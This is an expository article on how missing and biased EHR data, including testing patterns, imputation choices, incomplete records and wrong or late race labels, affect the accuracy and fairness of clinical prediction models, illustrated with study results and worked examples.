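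Moving a model to another hospital changes the test-ordering habits all at once. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals the data came from, and that such models need updating as practice changes. The first Epic Sepsis Model, sold by a large US maker of EHR software, had an AUROC from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Differences in ordering habits are one plausible cause of this range, but the patients and the definitions of sepsis may also have differed.

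A model that relies on orders can also make correct predictions too late to help. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) checked for this by counting only predictions made before clinicians acted. Under one definition of sepsis, AUROC fell to 0.75 when only predictions made before the first lactate order counted. Using orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff made little difference. For the second version of Epic's model, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four sites, and 0.80 to 0.90 when judged against clinicians' recognition of sepsis. The median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians recognized sepsis, which suggests that this model does more than reflect suspicions they already had.

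### Do hospitals measure some groups less often?

If staff measured everyone by the same rules, the pattern of testing would be a fair but fragile signal of illness. Shi and colleagues tested this with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. They included 23,426 adults and counted measurements of 11 vital signs and 35 laboratory tests over the first 24 hours.

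To compare similar patients, the team used targeted maximum likelihood estimation. This method fits one model of how many measurements a patient gets and another of which group the patient belongs to, then uses the second to correct the first. The estimate is sound if either model is right and no unmeasured factor affects both group and measurement. The team adjusted for two severity scores, age, gender, insurance, language, religion and marital status.

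| Adjusted average in the first 24 hours | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.22 | 32.79 | 4% |
| Oxygen saturation readings | 30.64 | 28.83 | 6% |
| Temperature readings | 11.70 | 9.65 | 18% |
| Hematocrit tests (share of red cells in blood) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 9% |

Hispanic patients had 32.39 blood pressure readings on average. Men had 12.22 temperature readings and women had 11.26. Patients aged 65 or over had 12.2 readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. Older patients had fewer laboratory tests, however. Apart from hematocrit, the laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern by race.

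Most of these gaps are small in practice. The blood pressure figures amount to a reading every 42 minutes for white patients and every 44 minutes for Black patients. The gap is larger for temperature, which was taken about every two hours for white patients and about every two and a half hours for Black patients.

Shi and colleagues interpret the differences as a sign of implicit bias, but acknowledge that staffing and unmeasured factors could contribute. Their data can't separate these explanations. They adjusted for overall severity but not diagnosis, and two patients with the same severity score may need very different monitoring. The counts also include only readings that a nurse verified and saved. Every patient in the study had an arterial line, which tracks blood pressure continuously, so a missing entry doesn't mean the patient was unmonitored. Nurses on a busy ward would save fewer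 readings for all their patients.

Planned admissions may well explain part of the gap. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 sepsis patients at the same hospital, mostly from later years. After adjustment, patients with planned admissions had their lactate measured 1.7 times as often as others, and 20.0% of white patients had a planned admission, compared with 11.1% of other patients. A comparison that ignored planned admissions would make it seem that white patients were tested more because of their race. When the analysis accounted for them, the frequency of testing didn't differ significantly by race, and Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day (1.19 times those of white patients). Women had 6% fewer repeat measurements than men.

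In emergency departments, much of a raw gap in testing can come from differences between the patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white patients at that Boston hospital and at another in Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. After the team matched visits on age, sex, main complaint and the triage nurse's urgency score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. For troponin, a test for heart damage, the gap reversed, with Black patients tested 2.1 points more often.

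Black and Hispanic patients get some other tests more often than white patients and some less often. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (2026) cites an analysis in which intensive care staff measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in white patients, after adjustment for illness, and suggests that clinicians' anxiety may be a reason. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* reports arterial blood gas tests in 5.6% of encounters with white patients, 3.4% with Asian patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients. These rates are unadjusted. Organ failure scores were similar across the groups but were missing for more than half of the encounters analyzed.

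Testing rates seem to differ by group, often by only a few percent among comparable patients, and which group is tested more depends on the test. Implicit bias may explain some of the difference. Adjustment can hide bias, for instance if it includes nurses' urgency scores and nurses rate Black patients as less urgent than equally ill white patients. However, Chang and colleagues got similar results when they matched patients without the urgency score.

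### Filling in missing values

Most models need a number in every column, so developers impute, or fill in, the missing ones. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. Staff have measured blood pressure in 900 people in group A, and their average is 125. They have measured it in 300 people in group B, and their average is 145. The yearly risk of stroke is 1% at a pressure of 125 and rises by 0.1 percentage points per unit, to 3% at 145. If the unmeasured people in each group resemble the measured ones, group A will have 10 strokes a year and group B will have 30.

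The average of all 1,200 readings is 130, closer to A's average because A supplied three-quarters of them. Filling in missing values with the population mean assigns 130 to everyone without a reading. This barely changes group A's average, which rises from 125 to 125.5, but lowers B's from 145 to 134.5. A model that uses the correct relation between blood pressure and stroke will then predict 10.5 strokes in A and only 19.5 in B. It underestimates B's risk by a third because a smaller share of B's members had readings.

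A missingness indicator would recover most of it. The 800 people without a reading have 22 strokes, 21 of them in B, so the model would assign a 2.75% risk to anyone unmeasured. It would then predict about 28 strokes in B and 12 in A.

Here, filling each group's missing readings with that group's average gives exactly 10 strokes in A and 30 in B. But if staff measured people in B only when they looked unwell, and the 700 without a reading had an average pressure of 125, the true number of strokes in B would be 16. The method would still give 30, because the recorded pressures would be the same.

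| Value entered for the 700 people in B | Predicted strokes in B | True strokes if they average 145 | True strokes if they average 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (population mean) | 19.5 | 30 | 16 |
| 145 (group mean) | 30 | 30 | 16 |

The group mean is perfect in one case and almost doubles the risk in the other. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, studied this problem, and their expanded version of 2023 proves the general result. The average squared error of a fill is

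$$L=(c-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

where $c$ is the value entered, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the missing values. The better fill is the one closer to $\mu$, which nobody can calculate from the recorded values. Recorded outcomes can help, since the 700 people would have 21 strokes in one case and 7 in the other, but only if the hospital doesn't also miss strokes in the group it seldom measures.

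More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) predicts each missing value from the patient's other data, adds random variation, and repeats the process to produce several completed datasets. Analysts then average the predictions from these datasets. MICE normally assumes that data are missing at random, and statisticians often advise adding more variables, such as group membership, to make that assumption more believable.

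Jeanselme and colleagues compared four approaches on 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III. The model used the latest results of 67 laboratory tests from the first day in intensive care to predict death in the following week. Black patients averaged 5.24 test orders that day and other patients 5.86, though both groups had about the same number of different tests.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Population median | 0.748 |
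| MICE | 0.742 |
| MICE with group membership | 0.738 |
| MICE with group membership and missingness indicators | 0.786 |

The two versions of MICE without indicators have nearly the same AUROC. But if the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, adding group membership to MICE would halve the priority given to Black patients. It would also double the gap in false-negative rates, with the model missing more of the Black patients who would die. The same change produced the smallest gap between women and men of any method, so a developer who checked only for differences by sex would have chosen it.

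The size of the effect on Black patients is uncertain. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 3,600 people. If 6.5% of them were Black, as in the sample Shi and colleagues drew from the same database, the test set had roughly 240 Black patients, and only a fraction of them died. With so few deaths, a different random split might have given a much smaller gap, or a larger one.

Chance matters less in Jeanselme and colleagues' simulations, which have 100,000 people in one group and 1,000 in the other. When poor access to care removed half of the smaller group's values, filling the gaps with the group mean instead of the population mean changed that group's AUROC by more than 0.1 but hardly affected the overall score. Missingness indicators made predictions worse for the smaller group in that simulation, but they helped when the probability of a measurement depended on the value itself,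 as it does when doctors test people they suspect are ill.

### When should a model use the pattern?

Measurement patterns are reasonable inputs when they reflect clinicians' judgment of how ill a patient is, and when the hospital that supplied the data will use the model and keep checking its calibration. A hospital forecasting next month's deaths on its own wards would lose accuracy if it ignored which patients its doctors were worried about.

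Testing patterns should usually be left out of a model that will help decide who gets tested. If such a model treats the absence of an ECG as a sign of a healthy heart, it will direct more ECGs to people who already get them. The patterns should also be left out if missing results mostly reflect insurance or distance from a clinic, or if the label depends on the same test. Chang and colleagues note that developers often label untested patients as free of the disease. Having a blood culture then predicts a bloodstream infection partly by definition, and a group that gets fewer cultures will appear to have fewer infections. A model intended for other hospitals should also omit testing patterns, unless each hospital retrains it.

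Deleting the indicator columns may not stop a model from using the pattern of testing. If every missing value is filled in as 130, a flexible model can learn that 130 means "not measured". Varying the filled-in values randomly, as MICE does, makes this harder. Counts of past tests or visits carry much the same information and would also have to be removed.

Developers can check whether a model should use testing patterns by training it with and without them, then comparing the two versions in each patient group, in a later year and at another hospital. The comparison should include only predictions made before the first relevant test order. Random splits of one hospital's data, which both Gao and Jeanselme used, will tend to favor keeping the patterns because ordering habits are the same in the training and test data.

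## Do these gaps make predictions worse for disadvantaged groups?

The most direct test would be to score the same patients with complete and then incomplete records, and see which group's predictions worsen more. Complete records are hard to get, so researchers have used other methods and reached different conclusions. One team deleted data from real records, another filled in missing data, and a third compared children whose records already differed.

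### Deleting data to imitate poor access

In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2022) removed events from patients' records in MIMIC-III, a Boston intensive care database, to imitate different levels of access to care. They then measured how well models predicted disease from the remaining data.

Events in a medical record depend on one another. A man who can't get to a clinic misses his blood sugar test, so he gets no diabetes diagnosis and no insulin. The team therefore used a knowledge graph, a network that links related medical events, to make the simulated gaps more realistic.

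A model can miss more patients when linked records disappear together. Suppose every patient with diabetes has a diagnosis code, an insulin prescription and a blood sugar test on record, and a model can detect the disease from any one of them. If a simulation deletes half of all events at random, all three disappear for only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of these patients. If the three always disappear together, no sign of diabetes remains for 50% of them, even though the number of deleted events is the same.

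Getzen and colleagues found that linked deletion did more harm than random deletion, so studies that delete events at random probably underestimate the problem. Missing data also did more harm in groups that tend to have less access to care or seek less of it. Getzen and coauthor Qi Long told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the effect was worse for Black patients than for white patients, with strong disparities in models predicting hypertension and diabetes.

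The simulation is good evidence that gaps of this kind can cause unequal predictions, but it can't show how large the inequality is in practice, because the researchers chose how much data to delete. MIMIC-III is also an unusual dataset for simulating poor access, because everyone in it reached intensive care, where staff record a great deal in a few days. People with poor access mostly miss visits to ordinary clinics.

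### Filling in data that was missing at triage

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a version of TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency departments decide which patients need care first. It predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital, have an emergency procedure, or have a critical outcome (death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care). Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, how they arrived, and the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's conditions in the EHR.

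The data came from 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore by Black and non-Hispanic white patients. The team trained the models on the problem lists available at triage and tested them on each visit twice, first with the list at triage and then with the list as it stood at the end of the visit, including any hospital stay. The table shows the results for the admission model, which flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%.

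| Admission model | Black patients, list at triage | Black patients, final list | White patients, list at triage | White patients, final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| Average calibration error | 1.9 points | 0.9 points | 7.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Admissions missed | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False alarms among patients not admitted | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

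Across the three models, AUROC rose by 0.027 to 0.058, with no significant difference between Black and white patients. In the admission model, calibration started out much worse for white patients and improved more for them, but their false alarms also rose more. The gap in missed admissions widened from 3.1 to 4.7 points, to the disadvantage of Black patients, though this could be due to chance. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing problem lists are unlikely to cause large racial differences in this model's performance.

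The experiment filled more gaps for white patients. At triage, the problem list was empty in about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end of the visit, it was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of white patients' visits. Black patients more often left without being seen (15.1% vs. 12.6%) or went home from the emergency department (61.9% vs. 51.6%), which gave staff less chance to update these patients' problem lists. Teeple and colleagues also suggest that more white patients may have come from outside the area, so the hospital had less information about them at the start.

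The gains in AUROC are probably overstated, because the final list leaks information about the outcome. Staff have days to add diagnoses for a patient they admit, but only hours for one they send home, so a long final list is a sign of admission. The team repeated the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney failure, which can start during a stay, and got the same results. But staff are also more likely to add an old diagnosis, such as heart failure, when the patient stays, so this doesn't remove the leak. The method also can't fill in a disease that nobody discovered during the visit, and people with poor access to care may be missing those diagnoses most often.

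### Comparing children whose records differ

In *An individual-level socioeconomic measure for assessing algorithmic bias in health care settings*, Juhn, Ryu and colleagues (2021) tested two models that predicted which children with asthma at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota would have a flare-up within a year. They did not delete or fill in any data. They measured each family's socioeconomic status with the HOUSES index, which combines the home's value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms.

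The team compared children in the lowest quarter of the index with the rest. The main measure, the balanced error rate, is the average of the false-negative and false-positive rates. It was 1.35 times as high for the lowest quarter with the first model and 1.25 times with the second. Missed flare-ups account for most of the difference. The false-negative rate was 1.51 times as high for the lowest quarter with the first model and 2.01 times with the second, while the false-positive rate was 1.18 and 0.92 times as high.

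The published version, *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* (2022), reports that asthma severity was missing for 41% of the children of lower socioeconomic status and 24% of the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a review, describes these as the shares of children missing "relevant records" and attributes the worse predictions partly to the missing data. Both claims go further than the 2022 study, in which the percentages refer only to asthma severity and incomplete records are only a possible cause of the worse predictions.

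Juhn and colleagues mention unequal access to the clinic's online portal as one possible reason for the missing data. In a related clinical trial, 68% of families in the lowest quarter could use the portal, compared with 92% in the highest. Asthma control questionnaire results were available for 99% of children whose families had the portal and 77% of the others. Scattered care is unlikely to be the main reason, because nearly everyone in the county gets care from one of two health systems.

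These results are based on small numbers of children. The full test set had 290 children, about a fifth of them in the lowest quarter, and about a third of the children had a flare-up. The false-negative rate for the lowest quarter is therefore based on about 20 children, or fewer, since the main analysis covered only those with persistent asthma. If a model missed six of 20 flare-ups instead of four, the rate would be 1.5 times as high. Among children who met the criteria for asthma, 12% of those with lower status had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the others, but these percentages represent only four and 11 children.

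### Why the three studies disagree

Missing data creates a performance gap only if it adds more error in one group than in another. For groups A and B, the part of the gap that it causes is roughly

$$\text{gap}=m_B d_B-m_A d_A$$

where $m$ is the share of a group's patients who lack an input and $d$ is how much the error rate rises for a patient who lacks it. If 40% of B and 20% of A lack the input, and its absence adds 10 percentage points to the error rate in both groups, the gap is 2 points.

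In the triage study, $m$ was nearly equal in the two groups at the start, since about 36% of visits in each had an empty problem list. The model also had a full set of vital signs from that day for every patient, and a patient with dangerously low blood pressure needs urgent care whether or not his record shows an old heart attack. So even a large difference in how complete the lists were might have changed the triage predictions only a little.

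In Getzen and colleagues' task, the model has less other information to use when data are missing. Predicting future diabetes depends heavily on earlier test results, drugs and diagnoses, and the simulation removed related items together, which makes $d$ larger. The asthma study found a large difference in $m$, at least for severity, but did not measure $d$.

Incomplete records can also cause more errors for a sicker group when both groups are missing the same share of their data. Suppose diabetes affects 10% of people in A and 20% in B, and both groups' records omit 30% of diabetes diagnoses. A model that treats a blank as the absence of disease will wrongly treat 3% of people in A and 6% in B as not having diabetes.

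### Newer tests are also mixed

*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) tested models for dementia in two cohorts, one from a research study and one from routine care. People of lower socioeconomic status had higher balanced error rates in both, except with one type of model in the routine-care cohort. The paper cites the small number of these people in the data as an important cause. Missed appointments alone are unlikely to explain the gap in the research cohort, since research studies usually examine participants on a fixed schedule.

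Some other models perform equally well or better for disadvantaged groups. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (2024) found that models predicting childhood obesity did slightly better for African American children and those on Medicaid than for the whole population. The 2026 review cites one model of patients' social circumstances that did poorly for non-white and Hispanic patients, and another whose performance did not differ meaningfully between racial and ethnic groups.

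In the dissertation *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, Teeple (2023) examined a model that predicts death to direct palliative care. The model already predicted less equitably for Black patients, and none of the methods tested for handling missing laboratory results removed the disparity. Missingness indicators, which gave the best AUROC in two of the studies above, produced the largest disparity here and would have directed more palliative care to white patients. The result comes from a single hospital.

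*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests, covering 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The state databases hold over 97% of eligible discharges and follow patients from one hospital to another, so a readmission elsewhere in the state still counts. A single hospital's labels miss more readmissions for some patients than for others, and the statewide data remove much of this difference.

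In Florida, a readmission model retrained on local data had an AUROC of 0.72 for Black patients and 0.68 for white patients. It missed 28% of Black patients' readmissions and 41% of white patients'. But among patients who were not readmitted, it wrongly flagged 38% of Black patients and 30% of white patients.

Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is unfair to white patients or wastes resources on Black patients. They suggest that some of the Black patients counted as false alarms needed to go back to hospital but couldn't or didn't. Their data can't confirm this explanation because the state database only records visits that took place.

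The pattern could also arise without any missing data, because groups with different risks have different error rates at the same cut-off. Suppose a model calculates every patient's exact risk of readmission, which is either 10% or 30%, and flags the patients whose risk is 30%. Two groups have 1,000 patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% risk | 100 | 400 |
| Patients with a 10% risk | 900 | 600 |
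| Readmissions | 120 | 180 |
| Share of readmissions missed | 75% | 33% |
| False alarms among patients not readmitted | 8% | 34% |

The error rates are far apart even though no model could give these patients more accurate risks. Florida's Black patients had a higher readmission rate (17.1% compared with 13.9%), so the cut-off probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Comparing calibration or AUROC avoids this particular problem.

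The asthma result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Flare-ups were more common among children of lower status, so a single cut-off should have lowered their false-negative rate, but the rate was higher. Either the models really worked less well for those children or the small sample produced the result by chance.

### Missing, wrong and late group labels

Every comparison so far assumes that researchers know which group each patient belongs to. To check this assumption, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the EHRs of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in the census and other Census Bureau surveys (*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*).

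The EHR had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of patients. Census Bureau data show that this share ranged from 17.7% of white patients to 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander (NHPI) patients. A hospital that looked only at its own records would see the total but not these differences. The share was similar in England, where 18.3% of patients in a large database of linked GP and hospital records had no ethnicity code in 2023, according to *Exploring spillover effects following surgical de-implementation*.

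Among patients whose race and ethnicity appeared in both the EHR and the Census Bureau's data, the two sources disagreed for 8.0%. Disagreement falls to 5.4% if the sources are counted as agreeing when the EHR lists one of a multiracial person's races. It was lowest for white, Black and Asian patients and much higher for small groups. By the study's counts, about four in five of the patients listed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander in the EHR were in a different group in the Census Bureau's data.

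Some of the errors probably come from the options in a practice's forms or software. Of the patients listed as one race in the EHR but as multiracial by the Census Bureau, 86% went to large practices with no multiracial patients on record. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census but not in the EHR.

These errors changed the apparent size of health disparities. With race from the EHR, 13.7% of NHPI patients and 12.4% of white patients had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, a gap of 1.4 percentage points that could be due to chance. With race from the Census Bureau, the rates were 17.0% and 11.5%, a gap of 5.5 points. Most of the increase came from two changes in who was counted in each group. The NHPI group lost patients whom only the EHR listed as NHPI, who had less diabetes than those listed as NHPI in both sources. The white group gained patients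 with no race in the EHR, only 7.1% of whom had a diagnosis.

The census isn't a perfect standard either. Among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a similar Census Bureau survey around the same time, 5.1% had answers that disagreed. One person often answers for a whole household, and people sometimes change how they identify themselves. The gap of 5.5 points is probably closer to the truth than 1.4, but it may not be exact.

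Race can also be recorded too late to be useful. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025) used the same registry of primary care practices and looked only at 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded. For 73% of them, it was recorded after their first opportunity to report it, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days. The dates show when the registry had the information, so a practice may have known it sooner.

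The team then analyzed the first three months of 2018 twice, first with the race data available right after that period ended, which covered 59% of patients, and then with race data for all of them. The health data stayed the same, so only the missing race data could change the results.

| Measure | Average error in a group's rate | Average error in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
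| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 4.8 points | 1.3 points |

Patients whose race data arrived late were older and sicker and made more visits, so leaving them out lowered the rates for nearly every group. The differences between groups changed less than the rates themselves, because subtracting one group's rate from another's partly cancels errors that run in the same direction.

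Errors are larger in some states and practices than in the national averages. In Arkansas, an early analysis would have found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but three years later the gap was more than 5 points. For single practices, 13% of the estimated rates were off by more than 10 points. Guessing race from names and addresses significantly reduced the errors in estimated gaps between groups for only three of the six measures Gosciak and colleagues studied.

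Neither study tested a prediction model, but the same errors would distort comparisons of a model's performance across groups. Suppose a model misses 40% of cases in a small group and 20% in everyone else. If four in five of the patients listed in the small group belong to other groups, and patients are otherwise typical of their true groups, the model will appear to miss only 24% of the small group's cases. The gap will appear to be 4 percentage points instead of 20. An audit may therefore find no gap for a small group because the group labels are wrong. Comparisons of Black and white patients are more reliable, though late or missing data can still exclude many people whose health differs from that of the rest.

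### How much of a gap do incomplete records explain?

None of these studies measures how much of an observed gap is caused by missing data and how much has other causes. The asthma figures allow a rough upper limit on the effect of one missing input. If the model's error rate is 30% for the children of higher status, the ratio of 1.35 gives 40.5% for the lowest quarter, a gap of 10.5 points.

Now suppose that the model is merely guessing, with an error rate of 50%, for every child whose asthma severity is missing, and that it does equally well for all other children in both groups. For the higher-status children to average 30% with 24% of severity values missing, the error rate for children with a recorded severity must be 23.7%. In the lowest quarter, where 41% of values are missing, the average would be

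$$0.59 \times 23.7\% + 0.41 \times 50\% = 34.5\%$$

Even this extreme assumption produces a gap of only 4.5 points, less than half of the 10.5. Missing severity data would explain more if the starting error rate were lower, and other missing inputs could also contribute. The rest could also come from differences in the disease itself, too few lower-status children in the training data, or chance.

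Incomplete records are most likely to make predictions much worse for one group than another when that group is missing much more of its history, the model depends on that history, and no current measurement can replace it. Models that detect undiagnosed disease among people with uneven access to care fit this description. Emergency triage mostly does not, so the small differences that Teeple and colleagues found there are to be expected.

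The group with less complete records also varies between health systems. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on incomplete records predicts worse for Black or poor patients, or that it predicts equally well for everyone. Any difference depends on the hospital and the task, and for small groups it may also depend on whose record of race the developer uses.

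## How much can be repaired with data already held?

Before collecting anything new, a hospital can link its records to other databases, give underrepresented patients more weight, extract measurements from doctors' notes, or train its models differently. These remedies all depend on information already recorded, so they do least for people who rarely get care.

### Linking records to claims

Claims can fill in missing records of care that patients received elsewhere. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, linked participants' EHRs to claims held by Swoop, a company with data on over 80% of Americans. Software turned each person's name, sex and date of birth into two encrypted codes, and a match required both codes to agree. The codes protect privacy, but a woman who changed her surname after enrolling might not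 match. The team matched 95% of the 454,116 participants with usable codes. The table shows what each source held from 2011 to 2021 for the roughly 250,000 matched participants who had EHR data.

| Entries | EHR | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Days with care | 30.0 million | 32.4 million |
| Diagnosis codes | 34.6 million | 36.4 million |
| Procedure codes | 17.4 million | 39.6 million |
| Drug codes | 30.7 million | 20.5 million |

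The two sources have similar diagnosis totals but often cover different care. About 59% of the diagnosis, procedure and drug entries fell in months when only one source had any activity for that patient. But the team could compare only monthly counts, so it couldn't tell how many of the extra diagnoses were new diseases and how many repeated ones already in the EHR.

Hispanic participants had 20 to 33 more entries of each kind in claims, relative to their EHRs, than otherwise similar non-Hispanic participants. People with lower incomes or less education also tended to have relatively more in claims, so linking the two sources would probably add most to their records. Uninsured people had relatively more in their EHRs, so they would gain least from linking, and a study limited to patients with linked claims would exclude many of them.

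Few patients have insurance claims available to link to their health records. In PCORnet, the US research network, *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap* found such claims for 3.1 million (8%) of the 39.8 million patients with a visit in 2018 or 2019. A health information exchange, through which hospitals share records, can include uninsured patients, but only for care at participating hospitals.

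Linking EHRs to claims may matter most for models that predict new disease. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* compared the University of Florida's EHR with Medicare claims. The EHR contained 68.2% of deaths and about 40% of encounters. Its accuracy was 99% for existing hypertension but only 7.9% for newly diagnosed hypertension, so it usually showed who had the condition but not when it began. The linked data captured 100% of deaths and encounters by definition, because Medicare was the standard of comparison.

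Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models using both EHR and claims data predicted better than models using either one, but they did not test a model themselves. Linked claims can also make the evaluation of a model more accurate. Kar and colleagues used them to fill in outcomes missing from the EHR and found that using EHR outcomes alone had overstated AUROC.

### Giving some patients more weight

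Reweighting tries to correct the mix of people in the data. In inverse-probability weighting, each patient counts for several similar people, most of whom are missing:

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{P(S=1 \mid X=x)}$$

As before, $S$ is 1 for people in the data and $X$ is their recorded characteristics. If a tenth of the people with characteristics $x$ are in the data, each person in that tenth gets a weight of 10.

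Suppose a town has 8,000 insured adults, of whom 10% have diabetes, and 2,000 uninsured adults, of whom 20% have it. The true rate is 1,200 in 10,000, or 12%. The hospital has records for half of the insured adults and a tenth of the uninsured.

| | Patients on record | With diabetes | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 4,000 | 400 | 2 | 8,000 | 800 |
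| Uninsured | 200 | 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 400 |

Without weights, the rate is 440 in 4,200, or 10.5%. With them, it is exactly 12%.

Weighting works only if the patients on record are typical of their group. Suppose uninsured people come to the hospital mainly when they feel ill, so 80 of its 200 uninsured patients have diabetes. The same weights now turn those 80 cases into 800, and the estimated rate is 16%. Without weighting, the estimate would have been 11.4%, so weighting makes it worse in this case.

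Weighting cannot represent a group with no members in the data. If the hospital had no uninsured patients, an uninsured person's probability of being on record would be 0, and their weight, 1/0, would be undefined. Doubling the weight of every insured patient would still give a rate of 10%. The hospital could give extra weight to insured patients with low incomes, but this assumes that uninsured people are as healthy as insured people with the same income.

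A hospital can't count the people it never sees, so researchers use a representative survey to estimate the probability that someone appears in the hospital's data. Suppose the survey included one in 10,000 women in their thirties, and the hospital's data contain three such women for every one in the survey. The hospital then has data on about three in 10,000 of these women, so each gets a weight of about 3,333.

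In *To weight or not to weight?*, Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024) tested weighting on three biobanks (collections of biological samples linked to health records). They weighted All of Us and the Michigan Genomics Initiative to resemble US adults, and used existing weights for UK Biobank. The Michigan initiative had recruited mainly people about to have a procedure under anesthesia, so 49.2% of its participants had a cancer diagnosis. Weighting reduced that to 8.3%, close to the 9.5% in the survey used for comparison. Across all diagnoses, weighting lowered the typical prevalence by 39% in the Michigan initiative and 18% in All of Us, and raised it by 6% in UK Biobank.

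The team also estimated how women's odds of colorectal cancer compare with those of men the same age. National statistics suggest a ratio of 0.66 to 0.76. The table includes a second method, poststratification, which weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the data.

| Odds ratio, women compared with men | Unweighted | Inverse-probability weights | Poststratification |
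|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All of Us | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| UK Biobank | 0.68 | 0.67 | not used |

Weighting helped in Michigan, made little difference in UK Biobank, and moved the All of Us estimate slightly further from the national figures. Salvatore and colleagues think the All of Us result occurred because the difference between the sexes varies by race and ethnicity in that dataset, and they recommend analyzing racial and ethnic groups separately. Weighting also made the estimates less precise. Michigan's poststratified ratio has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.95, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 without weighting.

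Even after weighting, Michigan's data did not match the country's ethnic makeup. The white share fell from 83.1% to 65.1%, near the national 63.2%, but checking that figure alone would miss the errors in other groups. The Hispanic share rose only from 2.7% to 6.4%, compared with 16.5% nationally, while the Asian share reached 11.4%, compared with 5.9% nationally. This could happen if the weights distinguished white people from everyone else but did not distinguish the smaller groups from one another.

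Two other studies partly succeeded. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* weighted UCLA biobank participants by their probability of enrolling and reproduced 54% more known links between genes and disease. *Addressing Selection Biases within Electronic Health Record Data* used EHRs to estimate diabetes among New Yorkers aged 18 to 44. Weighting and related methods reduced the citywide error, but neighborhood estimates still tended to be too high. The study's simulations confirmed that these methods can fail when having diabetes affects who is in the data.

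None of the three studies tested whether weighting improves a prediction model. Giving more weight to one group can make predictions worse for another if the model lacks an input that explains why their risks differ, as in the earlier example of high blood pressure.

### Choosing primary care patients and searching their notes

*Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias* (2022) describes how Khurshid, Reeder and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Massachusetts, tried to make an EHR dataset resemble a traditional research cohort, whose members have regular examinations whether or not they are ill. They selected 520,868 adults with at least two primary care visits within one to three years and compared this cohort with convenience samples, which included anyone in the same EHR with enough data to calculate a risk score.

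They also trained a language model to find height, weight and blood pressure in doctors' notes. The share of patients with all of these measurements rose from 54.9% to 68.8%. Values from the notes agreed closely with those entered in the proper fields on the same day, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Some disagreements came from errors in the fields, such as a height of 5'6" entered as 56 inches. Without the notes, they would have had to exclude a quarter of the 198,184 people in the heart attack and stroke analysis. But the method can only recover a measurement that someone took and wrote down, and 31.2% of the cohort still lacked at least one.

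The team then applied a standard score for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, which has separate versions by sex and race. The table shows the average difference between predicted and observed risk.

| Calibration error | Primary care cohort | Convenience sample |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Black women | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |
| White men | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
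| Black men | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

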